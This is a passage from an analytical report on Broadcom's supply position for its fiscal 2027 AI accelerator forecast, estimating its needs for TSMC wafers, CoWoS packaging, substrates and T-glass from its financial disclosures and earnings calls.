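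The protection looks incomplete, though. Some of the $164.6 billion is for software, but even if all of it were for chips, producing them would cost only about $54 billion to $64 billion at the margins used above. Broadcom had agreed to buy twice that. Unless racks account for much of the difference, it was relying on further orders to use up the parts. It probably had good reason to expect them, because the firm revenue figure excludes contracts with an original term of a year or less and those that customers can cancel, and Broadcom says customers generally don't cancel.

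Broadcom is very profitable and could absorb a modest mistake. It generated $14.2 billion of cash from operations in the quarter to 2 August and ended the quarter with $24 billion in cash. A large mistake would be harder to absorb, because $55.2 billion of purchases in one year is more than twice that balance. The cut to Google's TPU 8i shipments that Ming-Chi Kuo reported could be an early test. If Broadcom's contracts cover the parts for those chips and no other customer takes them, it must either persuade its suppliers to accept a delay or pay for parts it can't yet sell.

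### Little sign of large prepayments

In June Tan acknowledged that money helps to get supply but said it was not enough. The accounts suggest that Broadcom had paid very little of its own money in advance by then.

Prepaid expenses, which would include payments to suppliers for goods due within a year, rose from $518 million in November 2025 to $641 million in February and $1.14 billion in May. Broadcom attributed the growth in its other current assets mainly to software contracts and prepaid taxes.

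Payments for goods due later would normally appear among long-term assets. Broadcom had $8 billion of "other long-term assets" in May, of which about $4.5 billion was revenue it had recorded but not yet billed. That leaves about $3.5 billion for everything else. Even if that remainder and all the prepaid expenses were deposits with suppliers, which is very unlikely, the deposits would total $4.7 billion, less than 4% of the purchase commitments.

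Broadcom may have made further payments to suppliers over the summer. Its other current assets rose by $2.5 billion between May and August, to nearly $10 billion. Broadcom's September release gives no breakdown, and the increase could equally have come from unbilled revenue or prepaid tax.

The lack of large deposits doesn't undermine the purchase commitments, since a supplier that trusts a profitable customer may not ask for cash up front. But without large deposits, Broadcom's suppliers had to fund most of any expansion themselves. If another buyer offers them billions of dollars in advance for extra output, Broadcom will have a weaker claim to any output it has not already contracted for.

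### Spending on plants and equipment

Broadcom's capital spending was $250 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, $231 million in the second and $532 million in the third. It forecast $1.4 billion for the fourth, according to StatementDog, which is more than in the previous three quarters combined and would bring the full-year total to about $2.4 billion. Tan and Kawwas have described two likely uses for the money, the expansion of Broadcom's laser factories and the substrate plant in Singapore.

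These sums could make a real difference to the supply of lasers and substrates, which need much less capital than leading-edge silicon. They are far too small to have paid for much of the wafer or memory capacity behind $115 billion of sales. Broadcom's property, plant and equipment, including its offices and existing factories, had a book value of $3.1 billion in August. That total must include any machines it has bought for TSMC or a memory maker and still owns.

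Broadcom also spent $619 million on investments in the third quarter, up from $23 million in the second. It did not identify them in its September release. Some of the money may have gone to suppliers, since Kawwas said Broadcom invests alongside them, but it could equally have gone into other companies.

### Inventory covers about two months

Companies can stockpile parts to guard against shortages, and Broadcom's inventory nearly doubled in nine months. It was $2.27 billion in November 2025, $2.96 billion in February, $4.33 billion in May and $4.52 billion in August.

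A better measure is how many days the inventory would last at the current rate of production costs. It rose from 58 days in November to 68 in February and 86 in May. The May increase looks like preparation for the next quarter's shipments. Broadcom said the increase was mainly to support higher expected shipments of custom accelerators, and finished goods had nearly tripled since November, from $682 million to $1.86 billion. Revenue from these accelerators then almost doubled in the following quarter. Production costs grew much faster than inventory over those three months, so the August inventory would last only about 60 days.

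Raw materials amounted to $669 million in May, so Broadcom did not hold a large stock of memory. Its inventory is evidence that it could meet its forecasts for the quarter ahead. For most of fiscal 2027, it will depend on parts that suppliers have not yet delivered and in many cases have not yet made.

### Risk warnings and legal weight

Broadcom's 10-Q for May contains much the same standard warnings about suppliers as its September release, but changes in wording between reports are usually more informative. In February Broadcom listed volatile financial markets, government policy and trade tensions among the conditions that could disrupt its supply chain. In May it added "geopolitical events" and "supply constraints", in the same report that first disclosed $128.1 billion of purchase commitments. The two disclosures are compatible, since a company facing shortages has good reason to sign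 long contracts, but Broadcom evidently did not think the contracts had removed the risk.

Tan's spoken forecasts have a different legal status from the accounts. In the September release, Broadcom invokes the sections of US securities law that protect "forward-looking statements". The prediction of more than $100 billion in revenue is that kind of statement. Under these rules, shareholders generally cannot win damages over a wrong forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the shareholders cannot prove that the executive knew it was false. On an earnings call, an executive can give the warnings by referring listeners to a written document.

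The legal protection for forecasts does not cover statements about the present or the past. Tan said the supply chain was already secured, which a court could treat as a claim of fact. Shareholders would still need to show that the claim was false and that Tan knew this or was reckless about it, which would be difficult because "secured" is such a loose word. The protection also doesn't cover financial statements prepared under US accounting rules, including the notes, so Broadcom has less legal room for error in the $128.1 billion than in Tan's predictions on calls.

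## Leading-edge wafers from TSMC

Broadcom's accounts give a total for its purchase commitments but no figure for wafers. The number of wafers required for the fiscal 2027 forecast can still be estimated and compared with what TSMC can produce.

Modern factories use wafers 300 millimeters across. Machines build up transistors and wiring on each one through many hundreds of steps, which take roughly three to four months. A finished wafer holds dozens of large rectangular chips, called dies, or hundreds of small ones. Every few years TSMC introduces a new generation of this process, whose chips fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same work. The names of recent generations, 5-nanometer, 3-nanometer (N3) and 2-nanometer (N2), don't correspond to the size of any part of the chip. N3 and N2 are currently the leading edge.

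AI accelerators use these processes because buyers are short of electricity and want as much computing as possible from each watt. Samsung and Intel also sell advanced manufacturing to outside customers, but neither makes large AI chips on anything like TSMC's scale. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on 15 October that everyone in AI works with the company. 张 published the remarks in Chinese in *台积电法说会*.

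Tan did not name a process when he discussed wafers in June. Most of the accelerators in the fiscal 2027 forecast probably use N3, as do most of those Broadcom shipped in 2026. TSMC began high-volume N2 production only in the last quarter of 2025, and N2 accounted for 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for N3. Some XPUs may move to N2 late in fiscal 2027, and more are likely to follow in fiscal 2028.

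### Wafers per million accelerators

A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d, when each die has area S, is:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The number of whole dies on a wafer is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus an allowance for the incomplete dies around the curved edge. The main die of an accelerator is often about 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For a die of that size on a 300-millimeter wafer, the division gives 88.4 and the allowance is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies.

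Some dies won't work. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defect is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, only 45% of 800-square-millimeter dies would have no defects. But designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so many imperfect dies can still be sold. TSMC does not publish the usable share for any customer's chip. A reasonable middle assumption is 65%, but the true share could easily be 50% or 80%.

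Most new accelerators also contain more than one compute die, because a single die can't get much larger. Tan said in June that XPUs were becoming "basically multi-die", according to MarketBeat. The table shows how many wafers are needed for a million accelerators if each has two or four full-size compute dies.

| Usable dies | Good dies per wafer | Wafers per million accelerators (two dies each) | Wafers per million accelerators (four dies each) |
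|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 63,000 | 125,000 |
| 65% | 42 | 48,000 | 96,000 |
| 80% | 51 | 39,000 | 78,000 |

The 5.5 million accelerators estimated for fiscal 2027 would need about 264,000 wafers, or 22,000 a month, if each has two dies and 65% of dies are usable. The need could range from 13,000 wafers a month for 4 million accelerators at the best yield to 42,000 for 8 million at the worst. A design with four full-size dies would need 44,000 a month for 5.5 million units, but chips that large would sell for more, so Broadcom would need fewer of them to reach its forecast. These figures leave out Broadcom's switches and signal processors, some of which also need leading-edge wafers.

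### Comparing the need with TSMC's output

TSMC reports revenue by process but not monthly wafer output, so any comparison depends on an assumed wafer price. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, part of which came from packaging and other services. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarized a forecast that advanced packaging would bring in a low-teens percentage of 2026 revenue. If wafers accounted for about 85% of the quarter's revenue, N3 wafers brought in roughly $13 billion. At an average of $20,000 to $25,000 per wafer, that would be 175,000 to 218,000 wafers a month.

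Broadcom's 22,000 a month would be 10% to 13% of that output. Given the low and high estimates of its needs, the share could range from 6% to 24%.

The increase Broadcom needs is even smaller. You's estimate of about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to roughly 13,000 wafers a month, under the same assumptions about dies and yield. Broadcom would therefore need another 9,000 a month on average in fiscal 2027, around 5% of TSMC's current N3 output. That is a large request from one customer during a shortage, but it is not implausible.

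TSMC has also been raising N3 output quickly. N3 made up 25% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter, when total revenue was $35.9 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. By the third quarter both the share and the total were much higher, implying that N3 revenue grew by about 70% in six months. Higher prices may explain some of this growth, but TSMC must still have found a good deal of extra N3 capacity before any of its new N3 factories opened.

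Wafers are a small part of the cost of the chips. At the assumed prices, 264,000 wafers would cost $5.3 billion to $6.6 billion, compared with at least $38 billion to produce all the AI chips in the forecast. Memory, packaging, networking parts and testing make up much of the rest. If TSMC raised its prices by 20%, Broadcom would pay roughly $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion more, about 1% of its forecast AI revenue. Broadcom, Nvidia and every other seller of accelerators can afford to outbid a maker of cheap phones for wafers, so price alone is unlikely to determine which of them gets more.

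### Why new factories will barely help in fiscal 2027

To expand capacity, TSMC first needs a building with exceptionally clean air and a steady supply of power and water. It then has to install the manufacturing machines. Some have only one supplier. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Once the machines are in place, engineers run test wafers, adjust the process until enough dies work, and show customers that chips from the new factory match those from the old one.

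In July Wei said it took more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is the time needed for a new process, and adding a factory for an existing one is quicker. In October Wei announced an additional N3 factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

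| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced in October 2026) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

Broadcom probably sells an accelerator about five months after TSMC starts its wafer, including several weeks for packaging and testing. For sales in fiscal 2027, which ends in October, TSMC would need to start the wafers between roughly June 2026 and May 2027. The wafers for the first half of that fiscal year should therefore already be finished or in TSMC's factories.

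On this schedule, the Arizona factory will open too late to contribute to fiscal 2027. The first new Tainan factory could supply some wafers for the final months if it opens early in its six-month window. Almost all the other wafers have to come from existing factories. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to N3, getting more wafers from the tools it has, and moving work between its 7-nanometer, 5-nanometer and N3 lines. Tan's claim about 2027 depends more on these methods than on new factories.

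Broadcom's fiscal 2028 claim depends partly on new factories that TSMC has yet to bring into production, while its 2027 claim mostly does not. If the $230 billion forecast for 2028 means twice as many accelerators of similar size, Broadcom will need about 44,000 wafers a month, starting in mid-2027. The new factories in Tainan and Arizona should be increasing their output by then. TSMC also expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, which would help if some of Broadcom's newer designs use that process.

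### TSMC's spending and the shortage

In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on buildings and equipment that year, compared with $40.9 billion in 2025, according to Longport. In July it raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced processes. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40% to 44% but left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

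One likely reason is that TSMC couldn't get tools much faster. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, said in July that the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. In October he called the supply of equipment tight but said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers. According to 张, Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's capital spending to reach $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. Hardly any of that spending could produce wafers in time for fiscal 2027.

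TSMC said on its October call that demand exceeded supply and that it was working to narrow the gap (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, and it plans to devote most future growth to advanced processes.

TSMC also forecasts slower long-term growth than Broadcom does. It expects its AI accelerator business to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year between 2024 and 2029, and said the rate would probably turn out higher, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in fiscal 2027 and again in fiscal 2028. Some of the difference arises because Broadcom's prices include memory, which is not part of TSMC's revenue.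 To explain the rest, Broadcom would have to take a growing share of TSMC's AI capacity, leaving other customers a smaller share, or TSMC would have to beat its forecast comfortably. Both could easily happen.

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC does not announce how many wafers it has promised each customer, so its earnings calls can't directly confirm Broadcom's reservation. On the calls, TSMC breaks down revenue by process and product type, but not by customer. High-performance computing, which includes accelerators, server processors and networking chips, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter, and smartphones made up 21%. The first category includes Nvidia's and Broadcom's AI chips and the second includes Apple's phone processors, but the figures don't show how much any of the three companies receives.

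Accelerators compete for N3 with other data-center chips. On the July call, Wei said that AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks, were reviving demand for ordinary server processors. VectorShift's summary of that call described TSMC as balancing its wafers among these processors, GPUs and XPUs. Some high-bandwidth memory also uses N3, because its stacks sit on a base die that TSMC makes. AlphaSense's summary of the April call lists these base dies among the uses driving the N3 expansion. A Broadcom accelerator may therefore need N3 wafers for its memory as well as its compute dies.

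Wei said that TSMC plans capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies. It reviews their spending plans, finances and available power, and has sent staff to check on the construction and electricity supply of data centers in the United States. This probably helps Broadcom, because its customers include Google and Meta and it can show TSMC plans several years ahead. It could hurt Broadcom if a customer's site falls badly behind schedule, since TSMC would have reason to doubt that the customer needs its wafers on time.

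TSMC's staff reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC said in January that its own wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI. Tan, by contrast, said in June that customers were ordering early "not because of shortage of our components" but because of other needs, particularly power.

Wei and Tan disagree partly because Wei was describing the whole market, while Tan was describing one buyer that says it has already reserved what it needs. Wafers can be scarce overall while Broadcom has enough for its own forecast. A tighter 2027 is harder to reconcile with Tan's assurance to Timothy Arcuri of UBS in June that Broadcom could generally get extra supply. Tan may have been right about the modest additions of the previous few months. But if demand already exceeds supply, TSMC can give Broadcom many more wafers only by producing more than it planned or by giving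 another customer fewer.

TSMC also appears to be asserting its bargaining power more openly. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that people in the supply chain saw this as the more important message of the October call. Broadcom could afford higher prices, but a smaller allocation would do far more damage, because each missing wafer could prevent the sale of about 20 accelerators, worth some $300,000 at the third-quarter price.

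The shortage reduces the risk that Broadcom's purchase commitments will leave it with wafers it can't use. If Google cuts its TPU 8i shipments by a million units, as Ming-Chi Kuo reported, roughly 48,000 wafers would become available, assuming two large dies per chip. Broadcom could use them for other customers or, if its contract allows, return the capacity to TSMC, which should have little trouble finding a buyer. Once production starts, however, the wafers carry the TPU 8i's design, and Broadcom would need a buyer for that particular chip.

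### Alternatives to TSMC

Arcuri also asked Tan in June whether Broadcom was considering other foundries, which make chips for outside customers, to give itself more options. Tan did not answer that part of the question, and Arcuri did not repeat it.

Another foundry could add little to Broadcom's supply in fiscal 2027. Engineers design a leading-edge chip around one manufacturer's transistors, memory cells and electrical rules. To move it from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, they would have to redo much of the physical design and have test chips made and checked, which would probably take more than a year. The new version might also be slower or use more power. Broadcom could design a future XPU for another foundry from the start, or have another foundry make simpler parts, but a design begun now would be unlikely to ship in volume before 2028.

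TSMC does not want to leave that business to its rivals. Wei said in October that the company wanted every opportunity it could get. He also said it was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk, on the condition that TSMC operate the factory. If those talks succeed, Broadcom's supply could eventually come from more places, but Broadcom would still depend on TSMC.

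### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of Broadcom's wafers, and all of TSMC's N3 production is in Taiwan until its second Arizona factory opens. If Broadcom's fiscal 2027 accelerators use N3, nearly all of their compute dies will come from Taiwan.

China claims Taiwan, and a blockade or a war could stop exports. Earthquakes are common and can ruin wafers that are partway through production. The factories also rely on a power grid that depends heavily on imported gas. In January TSMC's managers said that their first concern about electricity was Taiwan's supply. In April they said the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. They expected no disruption in the near term, but Broadcom's fiscal 2027 would not begin until November.

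TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion that it added in July for at least four more factories, some of them for packaging. Its first factory there makes chips on an older, 5-nanometer-generation process. Wei said in October that the second factory was complete and that TSMC was installing tools in it. N3 production is planned for the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the earlier schedule, but output will start low and rise gradually. Even if the factory eventually produced 20,000 wafers a month, that would be about what Broadcom's accelerators alone need in fiscal 2027, and Broadcom would have to share the output with TSMC's other American customers.

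The later Arizona factories have no fixed dates, and Wei said their schedule would depend on the market. Huang was very satisfied with progress in Arizona, but a shortage of construction workers remains a problem, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼投資美國，看好 AI 晶片強勁需求持續數年* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. TSMC expects a significant share of its N2 capacity to be in the United States eventually, with Taiwan remaining its main base.

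Broadcom would have little protection if production in Taiwan stopped in 2027. In August it held enough inventory for about 60 days of sales, and a supply contract would probably excuse TSMC from delivering after a war or a major earthquake. A short interruption might only delay some sales until fiscal 2028. After a stoppage of several months, Broadcom would almost certainly miss the $115 billion forecast, because TSMC would need another three to four months to finish any wafers it started once production resumed.

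## Advanced packaging, substrates and glass cloth

Finished compute dies still have to be packaged with their memory. TSMC's packaging lines have been short of capacity in 2026, and Tan's list of secured components did not include advanced packaging. Substrates were on the list, and Tan also said in March that Broadcom had secured them early, along with T-glass, the glass cloth inside them.

### The layers of an accelerator

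The package usually has a metal lid on top, which carries heat to the cooling system. Beneath the lid, the compute dies and stacks of HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. The interposer sits on the substrate, and solder balls under the substrate join the package to the server's circuit board.

The wiring gets coarser at each level. The contacts between a die and the interposer are typically a few hundredths of a millimeter apart, while the solder balls at the bottom are around a millimeter apart. One HBM stack has more than a thousand data lines running to the compute die next to it. The wiring in a substrate is too coarse to carry that many, but the wiring in an interposer is fine enough. Electronic Design described the effect as moving signals as if everything were on one large chip. The substrate brings in power and spreads the remaining connections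 out to the spacing of the circuit board.

Broadcom also stacks compute dies on top of each other because a flat layout can grow only until it reaches the size limits of the lithography machine, the interposer and the package, according to its slides, *3.5D XDSiP Platform Technology* (2024). The largest version of this design can hold 6,000 square millimeters of silicon and 12 HBM modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. The lead product is smaller, with four compute dies, one input-output die and six HBM modules. Broadcom listed smaller interposers and less warping among the benefits. It is unclear how many of the accelerators in the fiscal 2027 forecast will use this design.

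### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work.

TSMC starts by making interposers, several to a 300-millimeter wafer. In the original version of the process, it etches holes into the silicon, fills them with copper to form vertical connections, and builds layers of fine wiring on top. Machines then place tested compute dies and memory stacks face down on the wafer, and heat joins their tiny bumps to matching contacts on the wafer. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds the surface flat, and thins the wafer from the back until the vertical connections show. It then adds larger bumps and saws the wafer into separate assemblies. Finally, TSMC or an outside company mounts each assembly on a substrate, attaches the lid and solder balls, and tests the finished device.

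Packaging can't be finished until all the parts arrive. One missing memory stack delays the compute dies beside it, and the whole assembly has to wait if there is no substrate. Mistakes are also expensive, since one bad joint can ruin several good dies and their memory.

Many of the newest accelerators use a version called CoWoS-L, as does Broadcom's stacked design. CoWoS-L replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in resin, so TSMC does not have to make one very large flawless piece. In research that I-Connect007 listed in September, TrendForce forecast that CoWoS-L would remain the mainstream method for AI chips through 2028.

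### Fewer packages per wafer

A lithography machine can print an area of about 858 square millimeters in one exposure. CoWoS-L interposers can be about 5.5 times as large. Large squares fit badly on a round wafer, so the number of interposers per wafer falls faster than their area grows.

The formula used for compute dies is unreliable for pieces this large, so the counts below come from fitting squares onto a wafer in a regular grid, excluding a 3-millimeter rim that TSMC can't use. The last two columns assume that 5% of packages fail.

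| Interposer area | Interposers per wafer | Wafers per million accelerators | Wafers a month for 5.5 million accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 mm² (2 exposures) | 29 | 36,000 | 17,000 |
| 2,800 mm² (3.3 exposures) | 16 | 66,000 | 30,000 |
| 4,700 mm² (5.5 exposures) | 9 | 117,000 | 54,000 |

The wafer estimate assumes accelerators with two compute dies of 800 square millimeters each. Together with eight memory stacks of about 120 square millimeters each, the dies cover roughly 2,560 square millimeters, so the middle row is the closest match. On that basis, Broadcom would need about 30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in fiscal 2027. It would need 22,000 a month for 4 million accelerators and 44,000 for 8 million.

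These wafers carry interposers, so they are separate from the 22,000 leading-edge wafers a month that the compute dies would need. As with the dies, the bottom row overstates the need a little, because accelerators that large would sell for more.

### TSMC's capacity and Broadcom's share

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS output. In July Wei called its capacity "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and similar items, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That would be $6 billion to $13 billion.

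Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity come from supply-chain sources. The most detailed appeared in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes and then in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| Date | Estimated CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | just over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | more than 130,000 (originally planned: 110,000) |
| 2027 | target of about 200,000 |
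| End of 2027, optimistic forecasts | 240,000 to 260,000 |

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which drew on Taiwanese reporting from September, also gave 130,000 for the end of 2026 but put 260,000 no earlier than 2028. The target of about 200,000 for 2027 fits both accounts and is safer to use.

If TSMC's capacity rises steadily toward 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, it will average about 150,000 while TSMC packages the chips that Broadcom sells in fiscal 2027. Broadcom's 30,000 would be 20% of that. For the range of 4 million to 8 million accelerators, Broadcom's share would be 15% to 29%.

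In July 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley expected Broadcom to use about 150,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, or 15% of the total, and Nvidia about 60%. You's estimate of 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 implies a similar share for Broadcom. At 16 interposers per wafer, those chips would have needed about 17,500 wafers a month, roughly 16% of the capacity TSMC probably had by then.

Broadcom would therefore need packaging for another 12,500 or so wafers a month in fiscal 2027, close to a third of the packaging capacity that TSMC is likely to add over the same period. Its equivalent request for N3 wafers was only about 5% of TSMC's existing output. Packaging looks harder to get than N3 wafers, and Tan left it off his list. Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon's chip unit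 was also getting more N3 capacity, and its accelerators will need packaging too.

However, TSMC can expand packaging much faster than wafer production. It beat its original plan for the end of 2026 by nearly a fifth. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Tools that TSMC ordered in August 2026 could therefore be in place by the spring of 2027 and help with the last few months of Broadcom's fiscal year. In July, though, TSMC had not decided how to divide its orders among the equipment makers, which were worried about delivering on time.

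Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* raised the possibility of higher prices, which Broadcom could afford. TSMC's forecast that packaging would bring in a low-teens percentage of its revenue implies a price of at most about $20,000 per CoWoS wafer, and less if much of that revenue comes from other kinds of packaging. A 20% increase would then cost Broadcom no more than about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027, just over 1% of its forecast AI revenue.

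### Packaging outside TSMC

Companies other than TSMC can do some of the packaging. Specialist firms such as Amkor already mount finished assemblies on substrates and are expanding. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and large cloud companies were turning to Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, for capacity that TSMC could not provide. It did not name Broadcom among those customers.

The main rival method is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Intel sets small silicon bridges into the substrate, under the edges of neighboring chips, instead of using an interposer. This saves CoWoS capacity but requires a larger and more complicated substrate, so it would be little help to a company short of substrates.

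According to trade reports from late 2025, Google planned to try EMIB in a TPU due in 2027, and Meta was evaluating it for MTIA. The next TPU generation will probably arrive too late to matter for Broadcom's fiscal 2027, which ends one month into the fourth quarter of calendar 2027. The MediaTek-designed TPU v9t is due that quarter, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026).

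TSMC seems unconcerned about losing packaging work. According to StatementDog's summary of the July call, the company said packaging capacity was still short and extra capacity from competitors would help it sell more wafers. TSMC is therefore unlikely to cut wafer supply to customers for having its dies packaged elsewhere.

Broadcom has also been looking for other manufacturers. In July, according to TrendForce, it signed a multiyear memorandum of understanding with Samsung that is reportedly worth more than $200 billion. Samsung makes memory, manufactures chips for other companies and offers advanced packaging. It is unclear how much of the memorandum, if any, concerns packaging, and a memorandum of understanding is usually less binding than a supply contract.

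The same month, the board of Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, approved a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore. The partners plan to invest $400 million in panel-level packaging, which builds the fine wiring on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer, according to *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture* (Han, 2026). A common panel size, 510 by 515 millimeters, has room for 49 of the largest interposers in the table, compared with nine on a wafer. *Powertech plans joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) described the venture's purpose as technology development. The factory was still only a plan in July 2026, so it is unlikely to package many accelerators before fiscal 2028.

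On the September call, Blayne Curtis of the bank Jefferies asked whether any XPU would use Broadcom's Singapore capacity, either for substrates or as a replacement for CoWoS ("co-ops" in StatementDog's transcript). Tan answered only about substrates. Investors still don't know how much packaging capacity Broadcom has reserved, or with whom.

### How substrate makers build a substrate

Accelerators use a type of substrate called FC-BGA (flip-chip ball grid array). "Flip-chip" means the chips sit face down, and the "ball grid" is the pattern of solder balls under the substrate.

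The substrate maker starts with a stiff core of glass cloth soaked in resin, with copper on both sides. It drills holes through the core and plates them with copper. It then presses a thin insulating film onto each side, opens tiny holes in the film with a laser and plates a pattern of copper wires. It repeats these steps until the substrate has enough layers, which can be 20 or more for large accelerators and network switches.

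Each additional layer in a substrate is another chance for a defect. If each of 20 layers comes out right 98% of the time, only 67% of the finished substrates will work, compared with 82% at 99% per layer. Larger substrates reduce output further, because a panel of 510 by 515 millimeters holds 49 substrates that are 70 millimeters on a side but only 25 that are 100, and a speck of dust ruins a larger piece of the panel. A factory's output of accelerator substrates can therefore fall sharply from one chip generation to the next, even if it runs as many panels.

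Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have produced most high-end substrates, but several makers are now expanding elsewhere. The Austrian company AT&S plans to invest up to €2 billion in Malaysia, financed entirely by long-term customer commitments (Hsiao, 2026, *AT&S to invest up to EUR2 billion in Malaysia*). South Korea's LG Innotek plans to spend more than 1 trillion won on a plant in Vietnam (Wang, 2026, *LG Innotek's Vietnam substrate investment plan comes as FC-BGA demand broadens*), but the plant will also make simpler substrates for phones. Both companies announced their plans around June 2026, probably too late to supply many accelerators in fiscal 2027.

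A buyer can "lock up" substrates by committing to take a maker's output for several years, and the maker uses that commitment to pay for the factory, as in the AT&S arrangement. AT&S expects to have at least five leading US technology companies as partners. Broadcom could be one of them, but no public evidence confirms it.

### What T-glass does and who makes it

Materials expand when they get hot, and packaging involves temperatures above 200°C because the solder has to melt. For each degree, silicon expands by about 3 parts per million, ordinary electronic glass by 5 to 6, and T-glass by about 2.8.

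Heating a piece of ordinary glass 100 millimeters wide by 200°C would stretch it by about 0.11 millimeters. T-glass would stretch by about 0.056 millimeters, almost the same as silicon. The resin and copper in a substrate expand much more than either glass, so the cloth has to limit their expansion, and T-glass is also stiffer than ordinary glass. Without T-glass, a large substrate is more likely to bend as it heats and cools, and some of the bumps under the chips may then crack later or fail to connect at all. The mismatch in expansion adds up across the width of a substrate, so accelerators, which use large ones, need T-glass more than most chips do.

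The Japanese company Nitto Boseki, known as Nittobo, makes most of the world's T-glass. T-glass needs a hotter furnace than ordinary glass does, and its fibers must be extremely fine and free of bubbles, or the tiny holes that substrate makers drill through the cloth will be defective. Other glass companies in Japan, Taiwan and China make or are developing similar products, but substrate makers have to test a new cloth for months before using it under chips worth thousands of dollars.

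Demand rose quickly because AI packages were becoming larger and more numerous. Phone processors and some memory products also use T-glass, so Broadcom and Nvidia were competing with Apple and Qualcomm for it. Nittobo had little reason to prepare for the surge because T-glass had been a small specialty, and a new furnace is expensive to leave idle if demand falls.

In 2025 Nittobo announced that it would spend about ¥15 billion on new capacity in Fukushima, to start up in 2027. The Japanese press reported that this would roughly triple Nittobo's T-glass output. Nittobo also arranged for Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan to produce some of its special glass cloth. But glass from a new furnace takes months to reach an accelerator, because one company weaves it into cloth, another adds the resin, a third builds the substrate and a fourth packages the chip. Even if Nittobo starts the furnace early in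 2027, few of the chips Broadcom sells by the end of October will contain the extra glass.

An early reservation with Nittobo or its customers would give Broadcom an advantage in fiscal 2027, because later buyers can't count on new supply. That makes Tan's March remark plausible. Neither he nor Nittobo has said how much T-glass Broadcom reserved. Broadcom usually buys finished substrates, so it may have reserved the glass through substrate makers.

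### Broadcom's substrate plant in Singapore

The plant that Tan mentioned in September belongs to Advanced Substrate Technologies (AST), a joint venture between Broadcom and TOPPAN, a Japanese printing company that became a major substrate maker. The plant opened on 29 September. Evertiq's *Broadcom and TOPPAN JV opens FC-BGA substrate plant in Singapore* (2026) reported that it was about 95,000 square meters in size and would make large substrates with many layers for AI accelerators and networking chips. AST has not disclosed how many substrates the plant can make.

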